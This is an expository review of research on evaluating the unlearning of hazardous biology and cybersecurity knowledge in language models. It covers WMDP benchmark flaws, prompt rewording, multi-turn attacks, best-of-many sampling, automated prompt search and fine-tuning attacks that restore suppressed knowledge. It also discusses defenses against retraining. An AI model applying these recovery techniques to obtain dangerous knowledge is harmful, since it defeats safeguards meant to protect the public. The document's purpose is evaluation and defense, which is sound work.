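In its first version of the benchmark, the Center for AI Safety reported that Zephyr answered 65.5% of the biology questions correctly before unlearning. If a model without the knowledge would get 25%, Zephyr knew 54% of the answers. If it would get 46% by choosing the longest option, Zephyr knew only 36%. However, the 65.5% comes from an earlier set of 1,520 questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues calculated the 46% on the 1,273 questions released later. Zephyr got 63.7% on the released questions. Raising the score expected without the knowledge from 25% to 46% lowers the earlier estimate of the share it knew from 52% to 33%.

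After unlearning, Zephyr scored 31.2%, well below the 46% that someone who knows no biology would get by always picking the longest option. The same formula therefore gives an impossible share of known answers, −27%. The unlearned model can't have been using the longest-option strategy. If the original model used it when it didn't know the answer, unlearning removed a test-taking habit as well as facts.

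This could lead a reader to prefer the wrong model. A model that has lost every hazardous fact but still picks the longest answer would score 46%. A model that still knows 8% of the answers but can no longer use any cues would score about 31%. In most papers, the first result would count as failed unlearning and the second as a success. A reader who takes the lower score as evidence of better forgetting would choose the model that kept some of the knowledge.

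A loss of cues is plausible because RMU scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text, and the answer options are part of that text. Overall MMLU accuracy hardly fell, so the model kept its general ability to take tests. Any loss of cues would have to be limited to the subjects that RMU disrupted.

There is also some evidence that scores can change without a matching change in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained some of their filtered models on deliberately false texts about biological threats, expecting their scores to fall, but the scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models more sensitive to biological concepts and so better at exploiting the test.

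But a model gets 46% by preferring long answers, and an ignorant model need not do that. We can't tell from Zephyr's total score alone whether it ever did. The models that scored above 50% without seeing the questions were several times larger than Zephyr, and Balepur and colleagues found that larger models tend to be better at this. If Zephyr never used the cue, 25% was the right baseline for it. The formula also assumes that knowledge and cues are unrelated, but a model may know the answers to the same questions that are easy to guess.

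So a model without the relevant knowledge could score anywhere from 25% to 46% or a little higher, and that baseline could change during unlearning. Researchers could narrow the range by giving the model the answer options without the questions, both before and after unlearning. If choices-only accuracy fell from 45% to 25%, much of the fall in the main score could come from the model losing its ability to use cues in the options. If it was near 25% both times, the usual reading would be much safer. Balepur and colleagues already recommend reporting choices-only results as a baseline, and the test needs no new questions.

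### Leaked questions

WMDP has been public since March 2024, so developers may have accidentally trained later models on its questions. To guard against this, O'Brien and colleagues included Llama 3.3 in their audit, because its reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023. Llama 3.3 had the highest choices-only score of the three models, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the shortcuts. Leaked questions could still affect the scores of models with more recent training data, including any that a developer might want to release today.

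Leaks could distort a forgetting score in either direction. If a model has memorized test items, its score before unlearning is too high, and part of the drop may come from losing those items. If some memorized answers survive unlearning, the model will look more knowledgeable than it is. A reviewer should worry more about a developer who tunes a method until the model fails the public questions, because nearby knowledge could remain. Questions the developer has never seen protect against this, as the Center for AI Safety's private set did on a small scale. Balepur and colleagues' memorization prompts could also help, but they detect only exact copies and would miss a test with shuffled options.

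The Center for AI Safety notes that its writers drew many of the biology questions from open-access papers, which developers probably also included in their training data. It therefore expects the benchmark to over-represent memorized facts.

### Recall, troubleshooting and reasoning

The team also acknowledges that a model that has memorized a concept may do as well on a multiple-choice question as one that understands it, and that some hazards may appear only in tests of a complete task. The biology questions cover some tacit knowledge, including the kind people need to troubleshoot experiments. But a model answering a four-option question only has to recognize the correct diagnosis, while someone whose experiment has failed has to think of it. O'Brien and colleagues add that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images and using tools.

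The team gives three reasons for testing knowledge anyway. Laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment and materials easier to get, which would make lack of knowledge a larger part of the obstacle. Some knowledge helps people get around shortages of equipment and materials. And knowledge of more dangerous threats increases the expected damage even if other obstacles remain. These are good reasons to care about a high score, but they give less support to the claim that a model with a low score is safe, since a user could supply the facts and ask only for help with troubleshooting.

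A different problem with the cybersecurity questions is that many of them test reasoning. To check how well WMDP's questions match the texts that researchers use as the forget set, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, searched those texts for the longer words from each correct answer. They found at least one such word for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. Even these matches could be accidental, since four of the five cybersecurity matches they read had nothing to do with the question. One of those four questions asks for the output of a short program, which a model has to work out step by step and could not have memorized from the texts.

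From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that a model could learn the answers to roughly 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions from the forget set. The estimate is very rough. One genuine match in five, applied to 46.1%, gives about 9%, slightly below their range, and with a sample of five the true share of genuine matches could be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. They also read the first five matches rather than a random sample. The 46.1% is more reliable as an upper limit, although a word search would miss answers that the texts phrase differently.

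Their own unlearning method lowered cybersecurity accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points without severe damage elsewhere. They conclude that RMU's much larger reduction comes from disrupting the model's reasoning about the whole subject, whether or not the forget set contained the answer. If so, a lower score can mean that a method removed more knowledge or that it did more general damage to the model's ability in the field. Either might be good enough for the developer of a closed model, but anyone judging whether the knowledge could come back needs to know which happened.

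### Uneven coverage

A model can also get a low total score while retaining a whole category of knowledge. In the first version of the benchmark, 345 of the 1,520 biology questions concerned research on viral vectors, which scientists also use to deliver gene therapy. Only 152 were in the "expanding access" category, which covers ways for people to obtain dangerous agents. If a model knew the answers to all 152 and guessed on the other biology questions, it would score about 32.5%, close to what Zephyr scored after unlearning. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the model had forgotten nearly everything.

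Developers could avoid this by reporting each category separately. The results would be less precise, because chance alone would move the score on 152 questions by about seven points in either direction. Some chemistry categories are too small to be useful on their own. The first version had only 20 questions on purification and 15 on avoiding detection.

Some researchers instead combine the scores further. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) merges biology and cybersecurity accuracy into one number by squaring both, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Zephyr's 31.2% and 28.2% after RMU become 29.7%. A model with 25% in one field and 34% in the other would get almost the same result, despite keeping noticeably more knowledge in the second. Chemistry is often left out. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) mentions the benchmark's 408 chemistry questions but tests unlearning only on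 biology and cybersecurity, as the original team did.

### The case for the benchmark

Researchers have good reasons to keep using WMDP. The expensive work of writing and checking the questions is finished, and a program can score a model without paying experts to read its answers. Because the questions are public, anyone can repeat the test. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that multiple choice suits models not trained for conversation, like their own. Tests with open-ended answers are possible, but *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) notes that researchers have mostly used multiple choice to judge whether a method removed a capability.

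The faults in the questions also matter less for high scores than for low ones. GPT-4 got 82.2% of the biology questions right. The best score that any model in the audit achieved without seeing the questions was 54.67%. Even if we assume a model could get that score with no knowledge, GPT-4 still knew about 61% of the answers. Cues can't explain a score that high, and Hu and colleagues accept that the benchmark is still useful for testing whether a model has kept its abilities in a hazardous field.

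The Center for AI Safety offered WMDP as a proxy and suggested that a model scoring above some threshold could go on to more thorough evaluation, such as testing by biosecurity experts. This use suits the benchmark because cues and leaked questions would mostly cause false alarms, which waste time and money. The benchmark is least reliable when a developer uses a low score to justify skipping expert testing.

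## Asking in other ways: open answers, reworded questions and conversation

A forgetting score is based on one attempt at each question in one fixed format. But someone who wants dangerous information from a model can choose their own words, object to a bad answer, and try again as often as they like. The second claim in the case for release is that the model can't produce the knowledge however anyone asks, so evaluators have to test that claim by asking in different ways.

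### Why the form of a question matters

Rewording a question changes the model's activations, which may match different stored patterns. Unlearning also trains the model on particular texts, so a question worded unlike those texts might not trigger RMU's scrambling, and the later layers could then process it normally.

Test results can also depend on how a program picks words from the model's probabilities. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) point out that most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Chatbots usually sample, picking at random according to the probabilities. If unlearning has made the first word of an answer improbable, greedy decoding will never choose it, but sampling occasionally will. Once that word is in place, the model may give the rest of the answer a high probability.

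An evaluator with query access can send text and read the replies, sometimes with their probabilities, but can't inspect or change the weights. If the model gives a specific correct answer that it could hardly have guessed, the knowledge is still there and the second claim, that the model has forgotten it, is false. If the model fails every time, the evaluator has learned only about the wordings they tried, so the strength of the evidence for forgetting depends on how thoroughly they tested.

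### Written answers

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared twelve unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, using Llama-3 8B Instruct. They sorted the methods into three families:

- Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is an example.
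- Representation-misalignment methods, such as RMU, disrupt the activations.
- Rejection-based methods train the model to respond to hazardous questions with a refusal such as "I don't know".

The researchers measured forgetting with the usual multiple-choice accuracy and with an entailment score. To get the entailment score, the model writes an answer, and a program judges whether that answer implies the correct one, which is taken from the original model's response. A lower entailment score counts as more forgetting. The researchers also tested the abilities the model should keep, using three multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, and two tests that require writing, one on following instructions and one on solving math problems.

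RMU and NPO had the same multiple-choice accuracy on the hazardous questions but very different entailment scores. The ranking of the families also depended on whether the researchers counted retained ability as well as forgetting. Divergence-driven methods generally did best on forgetting alone, by both measures. But NPO damaged the model's ability to write. Models treated with NPO did about as well as those treated with RMU on multiple-choice tests of general ability, but much worse on written ones. When Fan and colleagues averaged the two formats and combined forgetting with retained ability, the divergence-driven family fell to last place. Representation misalignment came first, and RMU was its strongest method.

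Rejection-based methods looked weakest on multiple choice, probably because a scoring program that reads only the four answer letters ignores a refusal. Their entailment scores varied much more. The best of these methods, direct preference optimization (DPO), also kept the model's written abilities close to the original's. A developer of a closed model might reasonably prefer DPO based on these results. For an open-weight release, I would give more weight to the poor multiple-choice score, since it suggests the model still has the knowledge and has learned to refuse.

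Written answers avoid the cues in multiple-choice options and the 25% score expected from guessing. But a low entailment score doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or is too damaged to answer, because gibberish also scores low. In one example from Fan and colleagues, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both chose a wrong letter and wrote nonsense when asked for an open answer.

### Fixed rewordings

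A model's score after unlearning can depend heavily on how researchers count failures to answer. In an early study, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) counted any reply that didn't name an option as wrong. Llama-3-8B scored 3.0% on WMDP's biology questions after LLMU, an older unlearning method, although guessing would give 25%. It was right on 59.4% of the questions it did answer, which means it answered only about 5% of the full set.

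The most effective rewording raised the score to 37.4%, which the paper reports as an increase of 1,150%. It did so mainly by getting the model to answer more questions. The share it answered rose to about 77%, while its accuracy on those questions fell to 48.6%. In cybersecurity, the same method's score rose 1,750%, from 1.0% to 17.8%, which is still worse than guessing. The researchers could not recover meaningful performance from Llama after RMU on either subject.

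In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods across three model families. They applied the same set of variations to every biology question rather than looking for a wording that suited each one. The original Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the questions correctly. After Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), which Fan and colleagues class as rejection-based, it scored around 30%, but one variation raised the score to 57.3% without any change to the weights. After correcting for guessing, the share of answers the model knew rose from about 7% to 43%, which is more than three quarters of the 55% it knew before unlearning.

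Luck can't explain this result. With 1,273 questions, a score of 57.3% is about 27 standard errors above chance, and picking the best of a handful of variations would add only a few points to a guesser's score. The 57.3% is also well above the 46% from always choosing the longest option.

None of the variations made much difference to RMU or to two other methods that preserved general abilities. Four more methods also resisted the variations, but their models had lost some general ability, which may explain part of the resistance. After RMU, only 40% of Zephyr's replies were valid letters, and about 40% of those were correct. The researchers credited all other replies with 25%, so the overall score, 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 25, or 31%, is lower than the model's accuracy on the questions it validly answered. The model may have kept some knowledge on those questions, or they may have been easier.

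Fixed rewordings are also a fairly easy test. Fan and colleagues used an automated search to build adversarial prompts and found that the family of methods that includes RMU was generally vulnerable to them. The search needs the model's weights, so attackers could use it on open-weight models.

### Follow-up questions

Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, tested whether unlearning holds when a conversation continues past the first answer. They tested Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B after unlearning with RMU, NPO and gradient ascent, a simple method that trains the model to give the forget texts lower probability.

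In one experiment, when a model answered incorrectly, researchers told it so, removed that option and let it answer again. Random guessing would get 50% of the questions right, with 25% on the first try and a third of the remaining 75% on the second. The gradient-ascent and NPO models scored 63% to 76%, and the two RMU models scored 54% and 56%.

After gradient ascent, Llama at first scored 24.98%, about what guessing would give. On the questions it got wrong, it then chose correctly among the three remaining options 67.5% of the time. Corrected for guessing, that corresponds to knowing about 51% of the answers, compared with 56% for the original Llama, which scored 66.9% in the first round. Both figures include whatever the models gained from cues in the options, but the unlearned model had evidently kept most of what the test could detect.

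A likely explanation is that unlearning had taught the model to favor one letter whatever the question. The cybersecurity results also suggest this. Five Zephyr models, trained to unlearn with different variants of gradient ascent and NPO, all scored exactly 26.57% in the first round. That would be a strange coincidence unless they gave the same letter nearly every time.

The first experiment gives the model some information, because ruling out an option requires knowing that it is wrong. Pan and Wang therefore also asked models to reconsider without any hint. Accuracy rose from about 25% to between 41% and 53% for the Llama models with gradient ascent and NPO, but stayed at 27% for Llama with RMU. In a separate test, they asked five questions in conversation, with feedback on each, before asking the question they scored. This added at most about 10 percentage points.

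The usual controls would have caught most of these serious failures. The gradient-ascent and NPO models scored 23% to 30% on MMLU, compared with 55% and 57% for the originals, so a developer would have had little reason to release them. The RMU models kept nearly all of their MMLU accuracy and leaked little.

However, RMU had a fault that single questions don't reveal. After five hazardous questions, Llama's MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 23%. Hazardous text earlier in a conversation apparently disrupts the model's processing of what follows. When Pan and Wang told this model that its answer was wrong, it changed its choice only 18% of the time, whereas the original model almost always did. They interpret this as rigidity and doubt that the knowledge is gone. Their study covers two small models and scores only multiple-choice answers, so it can't establish whether the knowledge is gone.

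### One attempt and the best of many

A forgetting score is an average over single attempts. Misuse depends on whether someone can get the information at least once. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of leaking it. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one leak in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a single attempt has a probability p = 0.1% of leaking the answer, the probability of at least one leak is 9.5% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 98.5% after 4,220. A model could therefore look almost perfect on average and still give the answer to a user who keeps asking.

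Reisizadeh and colleagues turn this into a measure called leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing answer among k. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, an evaluator can generate n answers, count the c that leak, and estimate

leak@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 200 answers leak, a random selection of 100 will include at least one of them about 75% of the time. Across three benchmarks, including WMDP, the researchers found that leakage rose sharply with k for almost every method. An earlier paper, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024), reported a case in which greedy decoding indicated success, although the upper bound on expected leakage exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. Sampling doesn't always change the picture, however. For two of the methods in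 that paper, the average over samples matched the greedy result.

The simple formula fails when attempts are not independent. Under greedy decoding, repeating a prompt gives the same reply, so a thousand attempts reveal no more than one. The formula also fails when some questions leak more easily than others. If an average leak rate of 0.1% comes from one question in a thousand that always leaks, further attempts on the other 999 reveal nothing. Reisizadeh and colleagues fit their results with a curve on which the unleaked share shrinks as a power of k, more slowly than the formula implies for a single fixed p. We would expect this if some questions leak easily and others hardly ever do. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, can do better than the formula predicts.

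An attacker who gets one correct reply among a thousand also has to recognize it without the evaluators' answer key. This is easier for attack software, which the attacker can run, than for a step in a biology experiment that takes weeks to test. A high best-of-many leak rate therefore overstates the danger from people who can't check the replies.

A public model may receive far more queries than any evaluator can send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries to try to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In its misuse comparison, the better of two methods had an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about five if the logarithm is natural. Larger samples improved the forecasts, but a forecast this uncertain can't rule out a rare leak.

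### Searching for a prompt that works

Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) automated the attack in *REBEL*. One language model rewrites a question, the unlearned model answers, and the program keeps the most promising versions for further rewriting. The researchers tested this on 100 WMDP biology questions with six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, using up to 4,220 prompts per question. They counted a question as recovered if the correct option became the model's first choice at least once. The table gives the percentage of questions recovered.

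| Method | What the training does | Original question | 1,000 samples, no adaptation | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDKNLL | Teaches "I don't know" directly | 32 | 66 | 93 |
| UNDIAL | Lowers the probability of the forget text | 26 | 51 | 85 |
| IDKDPO | Teaches a preference for "I don't know" | 28 | 58 | 69 |
| NPO | Treats forget text as a bad answer | 25 | 44 | 60 |
| SimNPO | Simplified version of NPO | 22 | 26 | 33 |
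| GradDiff | Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 21 | 24 | 31 |

Rybak and colleagues conclude that the knowledge is still in the models and that unlearning only hid it. But many of the recovered answers may be lucky picks. With four options per question, a model choosing at random each time would hit the right one at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time. A high recovery rate could therefore mean that a model changes its answer easily, and the 31% for GradDiff could mean that the model rarely does so, whatever it knows.

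The search also used the correct answer as a guide. The researchers told the rewriting model not to reveal the answer, but a rewritten question can still contain hints. In one of their examples, from a benchmark about fictional authors, the prompt included part of the answer. Some of the published rewrites of biology questions also differ in meaning from the originals, so choosing the expected letter doesn't show that the model knew the answer to the original question.

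Rybak and colleagues don't report a control that repeats the search with the same budget but targets an incorrect option. If that search succeeded about as often, the 93% would show only that prompts can push the model toward any letter. If searches for the correct option succeeded far more often, or after far fewer prompts, the difference would be evidence of remaining knowledge.

Another useful control is a model that never learned the material. *Leak@k* includes a question about the new number of a bus route in a news story. A model retrained without the story still gave the right number in at least one of 64 samples. It had either learned the number elsewhere or guessed it by luck, so the same answer from an unlearned model would be weak evidence that unlearning had failed.

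A model is less likely to answer an open-ended question correctly by luck. On the benchmark about fictional authors, Rybak's search recovered 8% to 60% of the answers, while the original questions recovered less than 5%. But the researchers found a case where the program judging the replies mistook an invented book title for a leak.

The forgetting score doesn't predict the search result well. NPO and SimNPO started within three points of each other on the biology questions, but the search reached 60% with NPO and 33% with SimNPO. On the fictional authors, the order reversed, with 36% for NPO and 60% for SimNPO. A developer comparing the two methods by their forgetting scores would learn little about which one a persistent user could get around.

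## Retraining tests: whether the knowledge comes back

Rewording the questions recovered little knowledge from models treated with RMU, which is partly reassuring for a developer who keeps the weights private. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also train it further. The third claim in the case for release is that nobody can restore the knowledge with a little more training. A relearning test checks this by doing that training and repeating the benchmark.

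If accuracy jumps from 30% to 65% after a few minutes of training, the unlearning offers little protection once the weights are public. The jump doesn't by itself show that the knowledge was in the weights all along, because the model may have learned it during the retraining.

### Uncovering or reteaching

Suppose an unlearned model fails a question about a virus, and researchers then train it on papers about viruses. If it now answers correctly, the training may have unblocked a fact the model still stored, or the model may have learned the answer from the papers, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

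If unlearning only hid the knowledge, an attacker could recover all of it with a little training, including facts they have never come across. If the training taught the knowledge again, the attacker would recover roughly what was in the training documents, which they already needed to have.

Researchers have often tried to separate these cases by counting the training steps or examples a model needs to recover the knowledge, and have treated quick recovery as a sign that the knowledge was only hidden. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge should need, so 50 steps could be fast or slow. Counting is also misleading for methods designed to slow training down, since a model can be slow to retrain and still hold every fact.

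### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger keep the tested facts out of the retraining data. They take facts that the model should lose, none of which can be guessed from the others, and split them at random into a training set T and a test set V. The unlearning covers both sets. They then retrain the model on T, as an attacker would, and measure its accuracy on V. Because T contains no information about V, any knowledge of V must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

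Training on T can still improve performance on V if unlearning taught the model to suppress answers across the whole subject. Retraining the model to answer the T questions should then restore its answers to the V questions too.

The paper defines removal precisely. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if the weights after unlearning would be the same, apart from the randomness of training, whichever year was the true one. In symbols,

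I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where θ is the original weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, Y the answer, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Accuracy on V stands in for this measure. High accuracy means the information is present, while accuracy near chance means it is probably absent, since a better attack might still find it.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts:

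- **Years:** major events of the 20th century and their dates.
- **MMLU:** the usual academic questions, grouped so that T and V never share a subject.
- **WMDP-Deduped:** WMDP without questions that test skills or repeat the same information.
- **Random Birthdays:** invented people with random years of birth, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

For each set, T had 628 questions and V had 157. The main model was Llama 3 8B. The researchers tried RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. They used plain text for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, since unlearning should remove a fact and not just one way of stating it.

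They measured success for the attacker with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

Among models that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on retained subjects, the recovery rate for facts from the model's original training was at least 88% for every method. Roger (2024) reports in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that no method came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts, even when unlearning was strong enough to begin destroying the model. He considers current methods much closer to refusal training than to removing knowledge.

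The 88% slightly overstates the attack's success, because both accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model got 70% of V right, a model that had lost all the knowledge and guessed would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model got 61.6% right after retraining. Correcting for guessing lowers the two accuracies to 60% and 48.8%, so the attacker would have recovered about 81% of the knowledge, which means most of it had still survived unlearning.

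Deeb and Roger also suggest that unlearning looks more robust than it is when the model learned the facts in a separate, later round of training, as it did with the invented birthdays. This counts against tests that use fictional authors, because researchers also have to teach the model those authors' biographies first, whereas models learn hazardous biology during their original training.

A reader commenting on Roger's post wondered whether the test is too strict. Even if someone removed everything about Harry Potter from a model with perfect precision, the gap might be so distinctive that a little training on Harry Potter would let the model infer the rest. The reply was that an attacker could recover the knowledge in the same way, so a developer should not feel safe. The objection is also weaker for dates and birthdays, which a model can't infer from what is missing.

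### The injection objection

The held-out design depends on T and V being independent, which is easy to get wrong. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, using Phi-1.5, a model released before the benchmark of fictional authors existed. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark and tested it on held-out ones. The two sets concerned different invented people, so training should not have helped, but accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 must have learned some pattern that gave away correct answers, and a relearning test on this benchmark could have counted the same gain as recovered knowledge.

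In WMDP, the longest option is correct more often than chance, so a model retrained on some of the questions could learn to pick it on the rest. Deeb and Roger removed overlapping facts from their version, but this doesn't remove the length cue. Always picking the longest option scores about 46% on the biology questions, so a rise from 25% to that level might not reflect any biology knowledge. The cue is a poor explanation for a rise to 60% or 70%, and it can't help with the Years set, where every answer is a four-digit number.

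Deeb and Roger also retrained the original model, which shows how high accuracy can go. To find out how much of the rise comes from patterns in the questions, researchers also need to retrain a model that never learned T or V. The paper includes such a check for the invented birthdays.

Feng and colleagues apply the same objection to searches for an adversarial prompt. A string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so giving the answers to 55% of 1,300 questions takes about 1,430 bits. The prompt is therefore long enough to contain the answers, although a search might not find such a prompt and the model might not be able to decode it. They recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. A limit on capacity would hardly help with retraining,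 which can adjust millions of numbers, so evaluators have to rule out injection through their choice of training data.

They also object that the verdict depends on the format of the test. After relearning, unlearned models regained about their original accuracy on WMDP biology under the usual letter scoring, but not under cloze scoring. The gap was particularly clear for models treated with NPO. Recovery also took fewer examples when the relearning data had the same format as the unlearning data.

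A developer could therefore report failure or success for the same weights, depending on the test format. The higher score should count for more in a release decision, because attackers can choose whichever format works, unless cues in the answer options can explain that score. Scoring the retrained model in several formats would at least reveal the disagreement between them.

### Recovery from unrelated material

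Another way to limit injection is to retrain the model on texts that don't contain the answers. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Łucki and colleagues trained an RMU-treated Zephyr-7B on five texts from the retain set. Its accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. That is more than 400 additional correct answers, far more than the model could have learned from five texts outside the forget set.

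In a more recent informal experiment, a researcher trained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B, each made with a different method, on school mathematics problems. WMDP biology accuracy rose in all six. The RMU version went from 28.1% to 69.5%, while its MMLU accuracy fell by about three points. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology.

The other five results are less clear. One model was so badly damaged that it scored 24.9% on MMLU, and the mathematics training raised that to 54.7%, so its gain in biology probably came from a general recovery. A variant of RMU reached 57.8%. The remaining three ended between 40% and 49%, about what a model would score by choosing the longest option. They may have regained test-taking habits more than knowledge of biology, and one of them was still writing incoherent text.

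The same researcher also checked whether the models could explain their recovered answers, mainly after a different intervention that altered the activations of the two RMU-type models without training them. Where an answer had changed from wrong to right, the model's explanation supported it in only 40% of cases for one model and 47% for the other. A smaller check after the mathematics training showed a similar pattern.

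These figures show that benchmark accuracy can overstate how much usable knowledge has come back, but they give only a rough estimate of how much recovery is real. The samples were small, and the explanations were often bad even for questions the models had answered correctly throughout. For those questions, 60% to 63% of explanations supported the answer. Some of the incoherence therefore comes from damage done by unlearning, which an attacker might be able to repair.

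### What unlearning did to the weights

Two models with the same forgetting score may have changed in very different ways. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, look for these differences in the weights and then check how each model responds to relearning. For each weight θᵢ they calculate

Fᵢ(C) = average over texts x in C of (∂L(x) / ∂θᵢ)²

where L(x) is the model's loss on text x, a measure of how badly it predicts that text. A large value means that a small change to the weight would strongly affect predictions for the texts in C. The researchers calculate how far the whole list of values shifts, in percent, between the original and the unlearned model. They do this for the forget set, for texts on neighboring subjects that the model should keep, and for general text.

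The three shifts place each unlearned model in one of four classes:

- **Unchanged:** every shift is below 1.5%.
- **Collapsed:** general text shifts at least three-quarters as much as the more affected of the other two sets.
- **Localized:** the forget set shifts more than the neighboring texts, and the model has not collapsed.
- **Collateral:** the neighboring texts shift at least as much as the forget set, again without collapse.

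Ataee and Triantafillou then trained 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on 50 documents from the forget set, with the same settings each time. The table shows six of them. The original model scored 69.8% in biology and 65.7% on general subjects.

| Method | Class | General subjects, before relearning | Biology, before | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | Unchanged | 65.7% | 69.8% | 70.5% |
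| RMU | Localized | 64.7% | 32.9% | 69.4% |
| Adaptive-RMU | Collateral | 61.4% | 26.9% | 68.7% |
| NPO | Collateral | 62.9% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| DPO | Collateral | 64.1% | 64.1% | 69.8% |
| Gradient ascent | Collapsed | 26.8% | 24.7% | 24.7% |

Among the models that still worked, Adaptive-RMU had the best forgetting score and also regained the most accuracy, at 41.8 points. Across all 11 models, those with larger shifts on the forget set tended to recover more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Much of this pattern is arithmetic, because every working model returned to about 69% and the ones that had fallen furthest had the most to regain. The correlation is therefore not strong evidence that more thorough unlearning is more fragile. RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, DPO and SimNPO each recovered between 97% and 100% of the accuracy they had lost.

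RMU did no better on Zephyr, the model from the original 2024 experiments. It lowered the model's accuracy, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, by 0.281, and retraining restored 0.278.

This test trains on the forget set, so the injection objection applies. The results still favor the view that the knowledge was hidden. After retraining, the RMU model answered about 460 more questions correctly, which is a lot to learn from 50 documents. The unlearned models also stopped improving almost exactly at the original model's score, which they would have no obvious reason to do if the documents were teaching them the subject afresh. A stronger control would be to train a model that had never learned the subject on the same documents.

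Low recovery alone doesn't show that a model is secure. The gradient-ascent model regained nothing, but it was close to guessing on general subjects, so there was no useful model left to attack. Even this kind of damage isn't reliably permanent, since Zephyr also collapsed under gradient ascent and then regained 16.5 points. Recovery can also be low because unlearning never worked. On the larger Qwen3-32B, RMU left biology accuracy at 83.0%, slightly above the original 81.5%, so there was nothing to recover.

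### How the verdict depends on the budget

Ataee and Triantafillou used a single training setting and acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and counted the steps each model needed to pass 60% on WMDP biology. The table gives averages over three runs for versions of Llama-3.1-8B. If a model had not passed 60% after 510 steps, the table gives its accuracy at that point.

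| Model | Starting accuracy | Lowest rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% | 126 | 66 | 66 |

TAR is a method designed to resist further training. An evaluator who tried only the lowest learning rate would have seen accuracy rise by less than two points in 510 steps and might have declared the model secure. With a learning rate five times higher, accuracy passed 60% after 126 steps. Rosati and colleagues conclude that none of the ten earlier defenses they tested withstood ordinary training once they varied the learning rate.

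The original model also had to improve to reach 60%, so some of the training must have added knowledge or practice with the test. Comparing the two models' step counts helps separate this from the effect of unlearning. At five times the lowest rate, the original needed 30 steps and the RMU model 40, so RMU added about ten steps to the attack. Starting scores also depend on how researchers run the test. Ataee and Triantafillou measured 69.8% for a model of the same family and size, so the two papers' accuracies are not directly comparable.

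Rosati and colleagues propose their own defense, SpecDef, which makes further training unstable instead of using unlearning. It rescales some weights and compensates for the change elsewhere, so the model's outputs stay practically the same. When they applied it strongly enough, every retraining attempt in the same range of learning rates ruined the model within about ten steps, which they count as a success for the defender. But they also prove that an attacker who understands the method can undo it by making the model larger, and that defenses that work by slowing training share this limit.

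A different defense had partial success. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, combined NPO with BECON, a method that flattens the loss on chosen texts so that each training step has less effect. They tested it on Zephyr by retraining the model on data from the WMDP biology forget set. After three passes through the retraining data, accuracy rose from 26% to 51% with NPO alone but stayed at 26% when BECON was added. When they used 60 examples, accuracy reached 63% with NPO alone and 36% with the combination.

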